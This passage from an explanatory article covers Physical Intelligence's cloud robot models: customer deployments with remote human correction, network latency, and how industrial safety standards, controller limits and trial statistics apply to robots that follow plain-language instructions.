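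### What customers actually get

Developers using Physical Intelligence's commercial API, which opened in beta in October, upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on computers that the company manages, and connect their robots to the model over the internet. The company lists applications ranging from kitchen work to filling dump trucks with a wheel loader. The robot maker Almond used the service for four days to train a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

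Running the model in the cloud means customers don't have to buy expensive chips, but the robot then depends on its network connection, and some early users had network problems. If the hosted models use π0.7's settings, a slow robot can tolerate a longer network delay. Even when computation is slowest, the delays π0.7 was trained to handle leave about 470 ms for the network on a UR5e, but only about 110 ms on a light robot.

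Laundry is one of the jobs customers already pay for. Weave, a San Francisco robotics company, folds clothes in a laundromat with a fine-tuned version of π0.6, and its remote specialists step in when the robot gets stuck. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) reported that adding Weave's data to the model's initial training, before the fine-tuning, halved interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. The model already had plenty of folding data from other robots, but data from the robot doing the work still helped.

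According to Popa's *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (2026), Weave's home robot, Isaac 1, which costs $7,999 or $449 a month, has the same kind of backup. A remote correction may last only five to ten seconds before the robot takes over again, according to *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

This kind of help can make an imperfect policy useful. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, ran π0.6 for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, as in Weave's chart, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could in theory look after 27 such robots, although in practice several would sometimes need help at once. Each correction also provides training data for a situation the robot couldn't handle.

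Remote help would work less well on the UR5e pair, since even the experts in the folding trials failed on about one shirt in five when they steered these arms. The robots that would gain most from transferred skills are therefore also the hardest to help remotely. Specialists could get better with practice, or they could correct the robot through spoken instructions instead of moving the arms.

None of these deployments relies on zero-shot transfer alone. Robot.com, for example, has placed nearly 40 of its wheeled R-noid robots with about a dozen customers and is working with Physical Intelligence on a custom model for the robots. The API beta has raised investors' interest in Physical Intelligence, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Dina, but it offers easier fine-tuning. In April, company co-founder Sergey Levine declined to guess when a system based on π0.7's results might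 be ready for real-world use.

Transfer could still be commercially valuable by giving customers a better starting point. A customer whose robot folds 80% of shirts on the first day can start practising and correcting immediately, while one whose robot folds none has to begin with teleoperation. It would be most useful for the first customer to know how many hours of its own data it needs to get from 80% to 99%, compared with the hours needed without the other robots' data. Physical Intelligence hasn't published that comparison for the UR5e pair.

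### Safety when the job is not on the list

A conventional factory robot does what its program specifies, so an engineer can check the program before switching it on. With π0.7, a list of training tasks doesn't cover everything the robot might do. Physical Intelligence demonstrated this harmlessly by asking π0.7 to clear a table by putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. All its training on that job went the other way, yet it followed the instruction far better than earlier models did. The ability that lets π0.7 fold shirts on new arms could also let it carry out a careless instruction that its developers never considered.

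Industrial safety rules focus on the whole installation. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard, covers the robot itself in its first part and the complete application in its second, including the gripper, the objects it handles and any fences or sensors. The installer has to assess the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is much harder for a robot that accepts any instruction in plain language than for one that only folds laundry behind a fence, so an installer might allow only a fixed list of instructions and keep knives and hot objects out of reach.

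The UR5e's own controller enforces limits on the arm, so they don't depend on the cloud connection. An installer can restrict the angle and speed of each joint, the speed and force of the tool, the arm's momentum and power, and the time and distance it needs to stop. The installer can also define boundaries in space that the arm must not cross. The arm stops if it exceeds a limit, whether the command came from a conventional program or from π0.7.

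Lower speed limits help considerably because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm at a quarter of the speed has a sixteenth of the energy. But strict limits can slow the folding, and a safety stop halfway through a fold may ruin the shirt. The controller also can't detect whether the gripper is holding a towel or a kitchen knife, and a gentle movement that is safe with a towel may be dangerous with a knife.

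The folding trials were scored out of six for grasps, folds and a neat result, not for safety, so an attempt in which the arms bumped each other could still earn full marks. Even if no attempt had involved dangerous contact, 30 trials would be far too few to establish that such contact is rare. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 10% for 30 trials. To show that dangerous contact happens in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without any, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

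A test on that scale would cover only the prompts and settings used in it. A different speed label or a higher guidance weight can change how the arms move, and each new task would need its own trials.

Some recent safety research tests a model's judgement instead of its movements. With *Gemini Robotics 1.5* in 2025, Google DeepMind released an updated version of ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise dangerous situations and instructions. Such a test could help screen out a bad request before the robot moves. It can't measure how hard a UR5e would press on somebody's hand, so the limits in the controller and the fence around the table remain necessary even if a model does well on it.
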